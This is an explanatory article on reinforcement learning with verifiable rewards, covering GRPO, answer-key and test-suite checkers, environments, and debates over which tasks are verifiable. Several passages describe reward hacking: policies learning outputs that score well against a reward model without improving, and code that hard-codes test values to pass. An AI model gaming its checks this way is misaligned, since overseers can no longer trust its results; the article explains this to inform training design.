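# Which Tasks AI Can Learn by Trial and Error Against Automatic Checks

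## How a model learns from automatically checked attempts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the system is a language model and the score comes from an automatic check. For example, a program might compare the model's answer with a known solution or run the model's code against tests. Nobody has to show the model how to do the task or read its attempts. Kyars's *What is RLVR?*, the preface to an online textbook on the method, also includes formal proofs and the use of software tools, since programs can check those too.

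The *policy* is the model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The *environment* is the setting, usually software, in which the policy attempts a task, observes the effects of its actions and can start again. An *attempt*, also called a "rollout" or "episode", is one complete try, from the start of the task to a scored result. The *checker*, usually called a verifier in the literature, is the program or model that accepts, rejects or scores the attempt. The *reward* is the number the checker returns, often 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected.

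The *base model* is the model before trial-and-error training begins. In its rawest form, it has only learned to predict the next token of a large body of text. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the raw model named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida and the deadline for a gambling law. Developers often fine-tune such a model on questions and answers first, and the fine-tuned version then serves as the base model for trial-and-error training.

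### Once round the loop

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop used by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The policy makes its attempts, the training software computes rewards, and an update changes the policy. For example, when the training software draws the task of fixing a bug in a software project, it opens a sandbox, an isolated computing environment containing the project's files. The policy reads files, runs commands, receives their output and edits the code until it stops. The checker then scores the attempt from signals such as a program's exit code or the share of tests that pass.

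This process repeats several times for the same bug, always from the same starting point. The policy picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the attempts differ, and some may pass while others fail. The update then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, to make the accepted attempts more probable and the rejected ones less so. The updated policy makes the next round of attempts.

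DeepSeek published the settings of one large run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each step used 32 questions in mathematics, coding and logic, with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek gave the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, no worked solutions to copy at this stage. The base model could already solve some problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and the run raised its score from 15.6% to 77.9%.

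### What the update tries to maximise

Write x for a task, y for an attempt, π for the policy and R(x, y) for the reward. The quantity that training tries to raise is

J(π) = E[R(x, y)]

where E stands for the average over tasks from the training set and attempts from the policy. If the reward is always 1 or 0, its average is just the probability of a 1, and J is the probability that the checker accepts an attempt. A policy that passes one task a quarter of the time and another three quarters of the time scores 0.5 on the pair. J refers to the checker's verdict and to nothing else, so a checker that errs changes what the policy learns.

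Most systems subtract a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, the work that gave RLVR its name, maximise

v(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here v is 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, π_ref is the reference copy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The constant β controls the penalty for drifting from the reference copy. A low β lets the policy drift further to increase reward, but Lambert and colleagues found that larger drift usually went with lower average scores across their full set of evaluations, which covered much more than the skills in training.

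### Comparing attempts within a group

The objective does not settle how strongly to reinforce any particular attempt. A pass on an easy task is hardly news, while a pass on a task that the policy nearly always fails is worth a good deal. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind Tülu 3, handles this with a second network, the value model, which learns to predict the reward. That network is typically about as large as the policy itself and costs a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped it. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes a *group* of attempts at the same task and uses their average reward as the yardstick. For attempt i in a group of n, the *advantage* is

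Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where r is the reward and std the standard deviation. An attempt with a positive advantage becomes more probable and one with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to its size.

Suppose the policy makes 8 attempts and 2 pass. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each pass gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The two passes total +3.46 and the six failures total −3.46, so they cancel. Other results for a group of 8 are as follows.

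| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

If only one attempt in a group passes, GRPO pushes the model strongly toward it, and if only one fails, strongly away from it. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to tasks with a pass rate near 0 or 1, so GRPO does not maximize J exactly.

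If all 8 attempts pass or all 8 fail, as in the top and bottom rows, each reward equals the mean. Every numerator is then zero, and the policy learns nothing from the computer time spent on those attempts. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, found that tasks whose attempts all pass become more common as the policy improves during training. Its system therefore keeps sampling until the batch contains only tasks with mixed results.

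How much this matters in practice varies. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trained a model to assess image quality, found that 3,282 of 20,832 groups (15.75%) had identical rewards throughout. DAPO's resampling eliminated these groups and improved the results a little, but each pass through the data took about 40% longer, so the researchers chose plain GRPO. Losing a sixth of the groups is tolerable, but the waste is much worse when a task is so hard that almost every group fails, and larger groups help with that only up to a point.

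GRPO in this form gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a successful bug fix included unnecessary steps, the update reinforces those steps along with the fix. Training distinguishes the useful steps from the unnecessary ones only gradually, by comparing many attempts.

The algorithm also limits each update. It divides the probability of an output under the new policy by its probability under the policy that produced it, and stops giving credit once this ratio leaves a band around 1. With a band of 0.2, the PPO setting in Tülu 3, a successful output earns no further credit once it has become 20% more probable. DeepSeek used a much wider band of 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage for R1, and reported that too low a value hurt performance and too high a value could make training unstable.

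### Imitation and human preference

The older way to teach a language model a task is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce them, token by token. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists several drawbacks: good demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect, the dataset doesn't change once people have written it, and qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct response to copy. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* adds that a model that copies human reasoning is limited by the quality of the human examples. Training against an automatic check needs no demonstrations. Someone must be able to write a program that recognises a right answer, but nobody has to know the best way to reach it.

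Imitation still works better when the model almost never succeeds on its own, because a demonstration gives it information that repeated scores of zero do not. This is one reason developers tend to combine the methods. Unlike R1-Zero, DeepSeek's finished R1 model first learned from thousands of examples of readable reasoning, partly because R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in one answer.

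Learning from human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) replaces the demonstration with a comparison. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, usually a language model with an added output that produces a single score, then learns to predict their choices. The standard assumption, as Liu and colleagues set it out, is that

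P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

so that a response scoring one point higher wins about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards responses with high predicted scores. This works for an explanation of opportunity cost, an example from Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where clarity and helpfulness matter and no answer is definitively correct.

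A reward model only estimates quality, so enough training against it produces responses that score well without being any better. This is usually called reward hacking, and it is why DeepSeek left neural reward models out of its reasoning training. DeepSeek did use preference-based rewards for general conversation, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second reinforcement learning stage, because it had seen that more steps might lead to reward hacking. When Lambert and colleagues trained on school mathematics, the verified reward worked better alone than with a reward model's scores added.

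A method counts as RLVR if its reward comes from automatic checks, whichever algorithm updates the model. DeepSeekMath introduced GRPO with a learned reward model, while Tülu 3 paired automatic checks with PPO.

### Three checkers at work

The simplest checker is an answer key. In Lambert's example, the task is to find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The model writes out its working and puts the final answer in a marked box. A short program extracts that answer and compares it with the correct one, 77. If they match, the reward is 1. The program doesn't check the working, so a muddled derivation that reaches 77 gets the same reward as a sound one. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues used this kind of check on 7,473 school mathematics problems and 7,500 competition problems. They added 14,973 prompts with explicit constraints on the response, each with its own small checking function.

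Code needs a different checker, a test suite, because many different programs can be right. In another of Lambert's examples, the model must write a function fib(n) that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the checker runs the function and confirms that fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1 and fib(10) is 55. Commonly, the model earns the reward only if all the tests pass, though some developers give partial credit for each test. These three tests don't fully specify the Fibonacci sequence, so a function that only stored those three values would pass.

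A proof checker is stricter. Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of its logic. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's verdict on the whole proof as one reward and adds another for the individual commands, called tactics, in the proof. More detailed scoring does not always help. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) compared several such rewards with plain success or failure, and one based on the number of tactics did slightly better while two others did slightly worse.

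The same idea applies to software with a formal specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a verifier that proves whether a program meets its specification. The model made 8 attempts per task and got partial credit for programs that built but did not verify. Average reward rose quickly, but the paper does not treat this as evidence of improved verification, because the increase could have come from partial credit alone.

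For agents, which are models that take a series of actions with tools, the checker often inspects the environment's final state. *UI-Mate* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires each task to have a fixed starting state, a finished state known to be reachable, and a checker that returns 0 for the starting state and 1 for the finished state. This catches checkers that reward doing nothing, but it does not guarantee that a checker accurately reflects the instruction, which *UI-Mate* tests separately.

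### From games to agents

This kind of training succeeded first in games, which can be scored automatically. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of training environments, cites as milestones human-level play on Atari video games in 2015, AlphaGo's mastery of Go in 2016 and grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019. Lambert traces the idea's use in language models to STaR and TRICE, methods from 2022 and 2023 that used known answers to improve a model's written reasoning. Other researchers used the results of running code. OpenAI's o1 brought the approach to wide attention in September 2024, and Tülu 3 named it two months later. Lambert recalls that the name was going to be "RL with Ground Truth rewards", which suited mathematics but not code, where a test can accept many solutions rather than a single true one. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 with a published recipe, which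 much of the industry adopted within the year.

R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, according to the RLHF Book, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model. Since then, the work has moved towards agents and longer tasks. The Chinese model in *GLM-5* (2026) learned from long interactions through asynchronous training, which can update the model without waiting for the slowest attempts to finish. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match the outputs of more than ten of them. It still used rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check, and had a model score attempts at other tasks using written criteria. By September 2026, Huang and colleagues reported that a single unit of DeepSeek's infrastructure was serving about 3 million sandboxes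 a day, with up to about 380,000 running at once.

### What it means to automate a task

For this kind of training, a task counts as automated when the system, once trained, does it without a person checking each attempt. DeepSeek needed an answer key to train and measure R1-Zero, but the trained model can attempt a new competition problem for which nobody has a key. This depends on the skill carrying over from the practice tasks to new ones. Lambert reports that it carries over to unseen questions and to some other domains, but not all.

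A model can meet this definition and still make mistakes. At 77.9%, R1-Zero still got more than one in five AIME answers wrong, an error rate that might be acceptable in a practice aid but far too high for payroll. The definition also allows for a good deal of human work, because people still choose the tasks, build the environments and write the tests, or at least set up the software that does so. They do that work once for each task or family of tasks, and the policy can then make millions of attempts.

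## The conditions a task is said to need

Several AI researchers have tried to say in advance which tasks suit training against automatic checks. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) lists five properties. The task needs an objective truth, meaning everyone agrees what a good solution is. Checking must be fast, taking a few seconds at most, and scalable, so that many solutions can be checked at once. The verdict should have low noise, meaning it closely follows the quality of the solution. Finally, the reward should be continuous, so that many solutions to the same problem are easy to rank.

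In *Verifiability* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, lists three requirements for the environment. It must be resettable, so that a new attempt can begin; efficient, so that the system can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score any attempt.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives another list of conditions in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal *Daedalus*. He looks for a "massive combinatorial space" of possible answers, perhaps too large to try one by one. The problem also needs enough data to learn the shape of that space or a simulator that can generate more, ideally both. Finally, it needs a clear objective to minimise or maximise, such as the score in a game or the free energy of a physical system. The list covers AI methods for science in general, including AlphaFold,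 which learned protein structures from known examples rather than by trial and error.

### Where the lists differ

All three lists include a measure of success, but their standards for it differ. Karpathy requires only that an automatic process can reward any attempt. A program that approved everything would meet that condition as worded, but the policy would learn nothing from it. Wei's low-noise condition excludes such a program. Hassabis wants a quantity to optimise, but does not list accurate measurement as a separate condition.

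Wei's speed condition applies to the check, while Karpathy's applies to the whole attempt. Suppose an agent needs six hours to set up a database and a script confirms the result in two seconds. The check is fast, but a training run with about 5.3 million attempts, as many as R1-Zero's, would take roughly 32 million hours of computer time.

Only Karpathy mentions the need to be able to restart the task. This is trivial for a written mathematics problem, since the training software can present the same question again. Restarting matters for an agent whose actions change something, such as one that sends emails or deletes files.

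The continuous reward that Wei lists as a condition is helpful but not essential, since Tülu 3 learned from all-or-nothing rewards. Wei acknowledges that most benchmarks mark each solution right or wrong, and suggests averaging the marks over many examples. The average shows whether a model is improving, but not which of two failed attempts at the same problem was better.

Only Hassabis's list includes conditions on the search space and the data. A large search space is a reason to use learning, because an ordinary program can search a small one exhaustively. The data matter because they narrow the search. Hassabis estimates that an average protein could take roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, and random guessing would never find the right one. Wei and Karpathy do not address whether the policy will find any successes to reinforce, except that Wei limits the claim to tasks that are "possible to solve".

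### When checking is cheaper than solving

Wei's list came from the observation that some tasks take much less work to check than to solve, which Wei calls the asymmetry of verification. Solving a sudoku requires trying many candidates against the constraints, but a finished grid can be checked by reading each row, column and box once. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, because the obvious check is to repeat the sum. Other tasks take more work to check than to solve. Anyone can propose a new diet in seconds (Wei's example is "Eat only bison and broccoli"), but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

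The 900-digit sum shows that training does not need this asymmetry. A computer can redo the addition almost instantly, so a checker could score millions of attempts. Similarly, *RLVE* (2025) describes a collection of training environments, including one in which a model must sort a list, which any computer can already do. Training needs a check that takes little computation, even if solving the task takes just as little. The asymmetry matters more for whether the trained system is worth having, since a task that an ordinary program already solves easily is useful mainly as practice.

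Work done beforehand can make an answer easy to check. Wei gives the examples of an answer key for a competition problem and a good set of tests for a coding problem. Someone has to solve the competition problem first to produce the key. Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* calls such a key "privileged information", which is available in training but usually missing when people use the model. Without it, Kim argues, checking a short final answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. For example, someone given only the number 77 would have to add up the primes below 20 to check that it is their sum.

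Another way to prepare is to build the problem backwards from a solution. A program can fill in a valid sudoku grid and then blank out some squares, which guarantees that the puzzle has a solution without the program having to solve it. The checker in *RLVE* tests the model's grid against the rules rather than the original grid, since a puzzle may have several valid solutions.

Most real-world tasks have no answer key or tests. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes the checker in advance. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, its checkers mainly erred by rejecting correct solutions, while the official ones more often accepted wrong solutions. Writing a checker in advance can't help with judging a diet, because the evidence doesn't exist until people have eaten it for years.

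Whether language models find checking easier than solving depends on the task and on whose work they check. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. It measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model gets 60% of its answers right, and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were consistently higher on mathematical and logical tasks, but models checking their own answers gained little on any task.

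*Hard2Verify* (2025) is more encouraging about self-checking. Three models checked their own solutions to open-ended mathematics problems step by step, and their verdicts agreed with human annotators more often than their steps had been correct. This shows only that the models did better than a checker that approved every step, which would agree with the annotators exactly as often as the steps were correct.

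### The comparison with P and NP

Theoretical computer science has a formal version of the asymmetry. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a witness, meaning evidence that an algorithm can check within a similar bound. Deciding whether a sudoku grid of any size has a solution is an NP problem, and a completed grid is the witness. Most researchers believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) applies the idea to AI training and calls checking that takes little computation "morally the P-versus-NP gap".

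The analogy with NP problems fits sudoku well, because an NP witness comes with the solution and can be checked without an answer key. It fits competition mathematics badly, because answers there are checked against a key. That check is easy because someone has already solved the problem, and the problem's structure has little to do with it.

P and NP also describe how hard the worst case gets as problems grow, whereas a model only has to do well on the problems it is given. Hassabis suspects that P and NP differ, but argues that training is a huge computation done in advance, which lets a network answer some very complex questions quickly and almost optimally. Natural systems have patterns, and a network that has learned them can ignore most of the possible answers.

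Some problems are easy to check but apparently impossible to learn. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) gives cryptographic functions as an example of something a computer can calculate but a model cannot learn. Factoring is a related case. Multiplying two large primes shows at once whether they are the factors of a given number, but a wrong guess gives hardly any hint about where to look next.

A model can learn to check solutions without learning to find them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained models based on a small language model, Pythia-1B, to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The models learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones but did not learn to produce valid ones. They were trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes rather than by trial and error, so the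 experiment does not show that reinforcement learning would also fail.

### Whether checking is easier in general

John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the comparison with NP is misleading. NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is unsurprising that checking is easier within NP. His counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that stops is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

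Commenters replied that this compares writing one easy program with judging all programs. If a program has no loops or recursion, anyone can see that it stops, and a checker can send back anything too tangled to judge. One of them compared it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches is very hard to judge, but the buyer can just ask for a taller one. The newsletter Computer Things offers another way round the difficulty. The author of a program can supply a witness, "it halts in N steps", and anyone can run the program for that long and see. (N may of course be enormous.)

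Another commenter proposed semiprimes, which are products of two primes, as a better example. They are easy to make by multiplying two large primes, but the commenter said that recognising one from the number alone would require factoring it. Here too, a witness removes most of the difficulty, because whoever made the number can supply the two primes.

The argument then moved to everyday delegation. A commenter pointed out that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and that catching a fraud often takes a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. The reply was that people tend to delegate work that is easy to check, and that reviewing seems easy because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. Writing secure software is easier than establishing that someone else's software is secure, because the checker has to rule out every attack. The defender of delegation answered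 that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has found it. Another participant noted that confirming flaws one at a time never shows that none remain.

The replies are strong when applied to training, because the designer decides what counts as an acceptable attempt. The designer can require a proof, a witness or a simple format, though this means rejecting some correct work. Lean rejects a true theorem if its proof has a gap. Wentworth's objection still holds for tasks where success means the absence of any fault. Passing a test suite, for example, does not rule out faults on untested inputs.

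### The verifier's law

Wei proposes a "verifier's law", under which the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Wei concludes that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

Taken literally, this claim needs a scale for verifiability and another for ease of training, and Wei supplies neither. It works better as a rule of thumb that better checks make training easier, other things being equal. Often they are not, because problems that are equally verifiable can differ in how often the base model solves them. The same answer-key program can score a problem that the model solves half the time and one that it never solves, but a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails.

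Karpathy has since said, in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, that a model's abilities depend on what AI companies choose to train for as well as on what is verifiable. Models were bad at counting the letters in "strawberry", a task that a line of code can check, until developers patched the problem. Verifiability alone is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, although this doesn't refute a law about ease of training.

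Zhao replaces the single scale with five levels of feedback: none, adversarial (where the target shifts in response to learning), noisy, indirect and direct. Program tests provide indirect feedback, because they can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. Compilation and formal proof provide direct feedback. Zhao also thinks that code suits machine learning mainly because a model can learn from every token of existing programs, whereas a pass or fail result gives it only a single bit. R1-Zero's gains suggest that Zhao underestimates how much a model can learn from that bit, although R1-Zero's base model had already learned from a great deal of text.

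The phrase "possible to solve" could make the law circular. If a checkable task stays unsolved, a defender can say that it was never possible, and then no result could count against the law. Avoiding this requires a separate test of possibility, for instance that some person or program has already solved the task. One counterexample under that test is guessing a random 20-character password. Its owner knows it, and a program can check any guess instantly, but the password has no pattern to learn and a wrong guess reveals only that it is wrong.

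Wei also makes a narrower prediction, that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties "in the next few years". Requiring all five seems to exclude the password, since all wrong guesses score the same, but it would also exclude most mathematics and coding problems with right-or-wrong scoring. If averaging over many problems counts as a continuous reward, as Wei allows for benchmarks, those problems qualify, but so do passwords.

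Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also says that benchmarks without the first four properties "would struggle to become popular". This weakens the evidence considerably, because if nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check, nearly all the solved ones will be too, whether or not that helped AI solve them. Testing the law requires a comparison with tasks that are hard to check.

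*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison. The paper calls a task fully verifiable if the input settles the answer, as in arithmetic, and ideally verifiable if further information could settle it, as in medical diagnosis. It calls creative writing unverifiable because the right output depends partly on taste. On mathematics benchmarks where the leading models' scores had bunched together, the top scores were all near perfect, but on most writing benchmarks they were well below the maximum.

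The pattern fits Wei's law, but "verifiable" here means that a task has a definite answer, not that the answer is easy to check. Low scores for writing may also reflect how graders mark it more than how hard it is to train a model to write.

Majumdar adapted the measure of bunching from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), whose own results give the law little support. Nearly half of the paper's 60 benchmarks had saturated, meaning that scores no longer reliably separated the best models. A benchmark's age and size strongly predicted saturation. Closed-ended formats such as multiple choice, which are about the easiest to check, had limited impact. However, the comparison by format mixed benchmarks of different ages. The study also left out benchmarks with ambiguous scoring, so it could not compare tasks that are easy to check with tasks that nobody can check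 reliably.

A proper test would rate a wide range of tasks for checkability before training, match them on the base model's success rate and the computing power spent, and then compare the gains. Neither study does this. Wei's law is plausible because of how the training works, but the benchmark record adds little further support.

### Specifying and verifying

Karpathy reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with earlier computing. In the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could write its method down as rules, as with typing, bookkeeping or calculating by hand. Karpathy calls hand-written programs Software 1.0. In Software 2.0, a developer states an objective, and training searches for a neural network that does well on it. Software 2.0 therefore automates tasks whose results people can verify, even if they can't specify the method.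 For example, nobody can write down rules for fixing every bug, but a programmer can often write a test that fails until a particular bug is fixed.

A checker is also a specification, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. It describes the result instead of the method, which is often much less work, but someone still has to know what the result should be.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) puts this into a simple model of human effort. The effort people put into specifying what they want is νE, where ν is the share of the task that is novel and E is the size of the task. Under this model, a ten-hour task that is one-fifth novel takes two hours to specify, even with perfect automatic checking. The formula is an assumption rather than a measurement. The paper argues that knowing whether an output is correct does not tell you what the correct output is. That goes too far for sudoku, where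 a checker and enough attempts will eventually produce the answer, but it holds where a person still has to decide the rules.

Karpathy wrote in a 2025 post that AI can learn tasks without a check only by imitation, or through skills that might carry over from other training. By 2026 he thought almost everything could become verifiable to some extent, and he suggested a council of language-model judges for writing. If so, the conditions are matters of degree and effort, and a task that fails one today may meet it once someone builds a better checker or simulator.

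### How each condition can fail

The table combines the three lists and adds a condition that none of them states outright, that the policy must sometimes succeed.

| Condition | Who lists it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard of success | Wei, Hassabis | Competent people disagree, or the standard omits part of what they want |
| Automatic reward | Karpathy | A person has to judge every attempt |
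| Fast check | Wei | The result takes months or years to appear, as with a diet |
| Many checks at once | Wei | Each check ties up a scarce laboratory, machine or expert |
| Many attempts | Karpathy | The attempt is slow or expensive, even if the check is quick |
| Fresh start | Karpathy | An action is irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer |
| Low noise | Wei | The checker rejects good work or accepts bad work, and the policy learns to produce the bad work |
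| Continuous reward | Wei | Every failure scores the same, so a near miss teaches no more than a wild guess |
| Data or a simulator | Hassabis | Too few examples exist to narrow the search, or the simulator departs from reality |
| Very large search space | Hassabis | The space is small enough for an ordinary program, so learning adds little |
| Some successful attempts | None outright | Every attempt in the group fails, so the policy has nothing to reinforce |

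## What the practice environment must provide

Fresh starts, many attempts and realistic responses depend on the environment rather than the checker. Training is easiest if the software can reset the environment to a chosen starting state, run many copies at once and run each faster than real time. The policy also needs an interface for observing and acting, and its actions should have the same effects as in real use. Developers can work around a missing property, but doing so usually takes extra time or human labour.

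The interface can be small. OpenEnv, an open-source standard for training environments, has three basic calls, according to its maintainers' *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Calling reset() starts an attempt; step() submits an action and returns what the policy observes, the reward and whether the attempt is over; and state() returns the environment's current state. In the word game Wordle, an action is a five-letter guess and the observation shows which letters are right. In a calendar environment, an action might move a meeting. The training software makes the same calls in both cases, but whoever builds each environment still has to make it behave realistically.

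### How many attempts fit into a year

The table shows how many complete attempts fit into a year of continuous running. The last column gives the time needed for 5.3 million attempts, the number in the R1-Zero run.

| Length of one attempt | Attempts a year, one copy | Attempts a year, 1,000 copies | 5.3 million attempts on 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3.15 million | 3.15 billion | 15 hours |
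| 10 hours | 876 | 876,000 | 6 years |
| 10 weeks | 5 | 5,000 | About 1,000 years |

Many tasks need far fewer attempts than R1-Zero made, and running more copies at once would shorten the times in the last column. DeepSeek's 380,000 simultaneous sandboxes could run 5.3 million ten-hour attempts in about six days.

Running extra copies does not bring the first result sooner. If each update requires new attempts by the latest policy, a ten-week task allows five updates a year, however many copies are running. Training R1-Zero took 10,400 updates. Asynchronous training allows more frequent updates, but each attempt still takes ten weeks to produce a result.

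### Exact simulators and real software

A program that applies the rules of chess correctly is a complete chess environment. Lean is likewise a complete environment for writing proofs, since training uses the same proof checker that mathematicians use. Such environments can be extremely fast. TextWorldExpress, a 2022 system listed in Gwern's *‘RL scaling’ directory*, simulates text games at a million steps per second, so a game of 100 steps would take a ten-thousandth of a second. Nearly all the computing time for an attempt then goes to running the policy. Skill at the game carries over to real play because the rules are identical, although a human opponent may play in ways that the policy never encountered during training.

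When a model practices on software projects or command lines, it runs real programs, and opening a new sandbox resets the task. An attempt takes minutes or hours, and its main cost is often the text the model generates. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) priced that text at $15 per million tokens, the rate xAI then charged for Grok 4. At that rate, a typical attempt at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, used 20,000 tokens and cost about 30 cents. An attempt at the newest training tasks used about 100,000 tokens and cost $1.50.

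A sandbox holds a copy of a project from one point in time, without the other developers or anyone who depends on the code, and this limits what the model can learn in it. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, heard that newer coding environments add an issue tracker, a code-hosting site and an editor to make practice more like an engineer's work.

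Web research is harder to freeze because pages change and nobody can restore the live web to an earlier state. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* describes a large collection of tasks released in July 2026, including one search benchmark that uses a fixed set of 100,195 documents. The fixed set makes attempts repeatable, but the policy gets no practice with pages that change or disappear.

### Imitation websites and offices

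An AI company usually can't run a private copy of Airbnb or Salesforce, and practising on the live service would create real bookings and customer records. Some owners also object to AI agents on their sites. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent. Developers therefore build imitations. Barber and Denain give the example of an Airbnb clone in which the agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and the checker verifies its answer.

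Office environments often need simulated people as well. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* gives the example of a customer who wants to return an item. The agent has to follow a written returns policy, look up the order and issue a refund while talking to a simulated customer. The checker inspects the final state of the order database and tests whether the agent followed the policy and communicated properly. Restoring the database resets the task. Each attempt costs little beyond the tokens for the agent and the simulated customer, so most of the expense is in building the environment.

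The newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that imitation websites cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI had bought hundreds, which implies a bill of several million dollars. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned prices of around $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack.

Behaviour learned in an imitation can fail wherever the imitation differs from the original. A researcher at an AI lab told Barber and Denain that many website clones are buggy, hastily generated and useless for training. The wording of tasks can also be unrealistic. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, agents in Calendar Gym, an environment built by the data company Turing, succeeded about 90% of the time when tasks named the exact calendar identifiers, but about 40% of the time when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language. Agents that practised only with the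 identifiers supplied would miss much of what makes scheduling difficult.

### Physics simulators for robots

A physics simulator calculates how a robot and the objects around it move, and draws what the robot's cameras would see. It can run much faster than a physical robot. *FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one to train a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to walk to a bowl and pick it up. A scripted controller first produced 150,000 demonstrations in about as many different indoor scenes. These amounted to 650 hours of robot experience and took about 40 GPU-hours to produce, or roughly one GPU-second per demonstration.

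The policy first learned to imitate these demonstrations. It then practised in groups of eight attempts from the same starting state, with a reward of 1 for picking up the bowl and 0 otherwise. Its success rate in simulation rose from 67% to 83% on 100 test cases. The researchers then tested both versions on the physical robot without any training on real data. The imitation policy succeeded in 17 of 30 trials (56.7%) and the reinforcement-learning policy in 22 of 30 (73.3%). With so few trials, chance could explain the real-world improvement, but the results show that a policy trained only in simulation can work on a real robot.

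Rayyan and colleagues varied the textures, lighting, camera positions and object positions, and added small errors to the robot's commands, to prepare the policy for differences between simulation and reality. Transfer to the physical robot still depended heavily on the policy's design. When they replaced the network that processes camera images, the imitation policy succeeded in 42% of simulated attempts but in none of 10 physical ones. When they specified joint positions as absolute targets instead of changes from the current position, it succeeded in 45% of simulated attempts and no physical ones.

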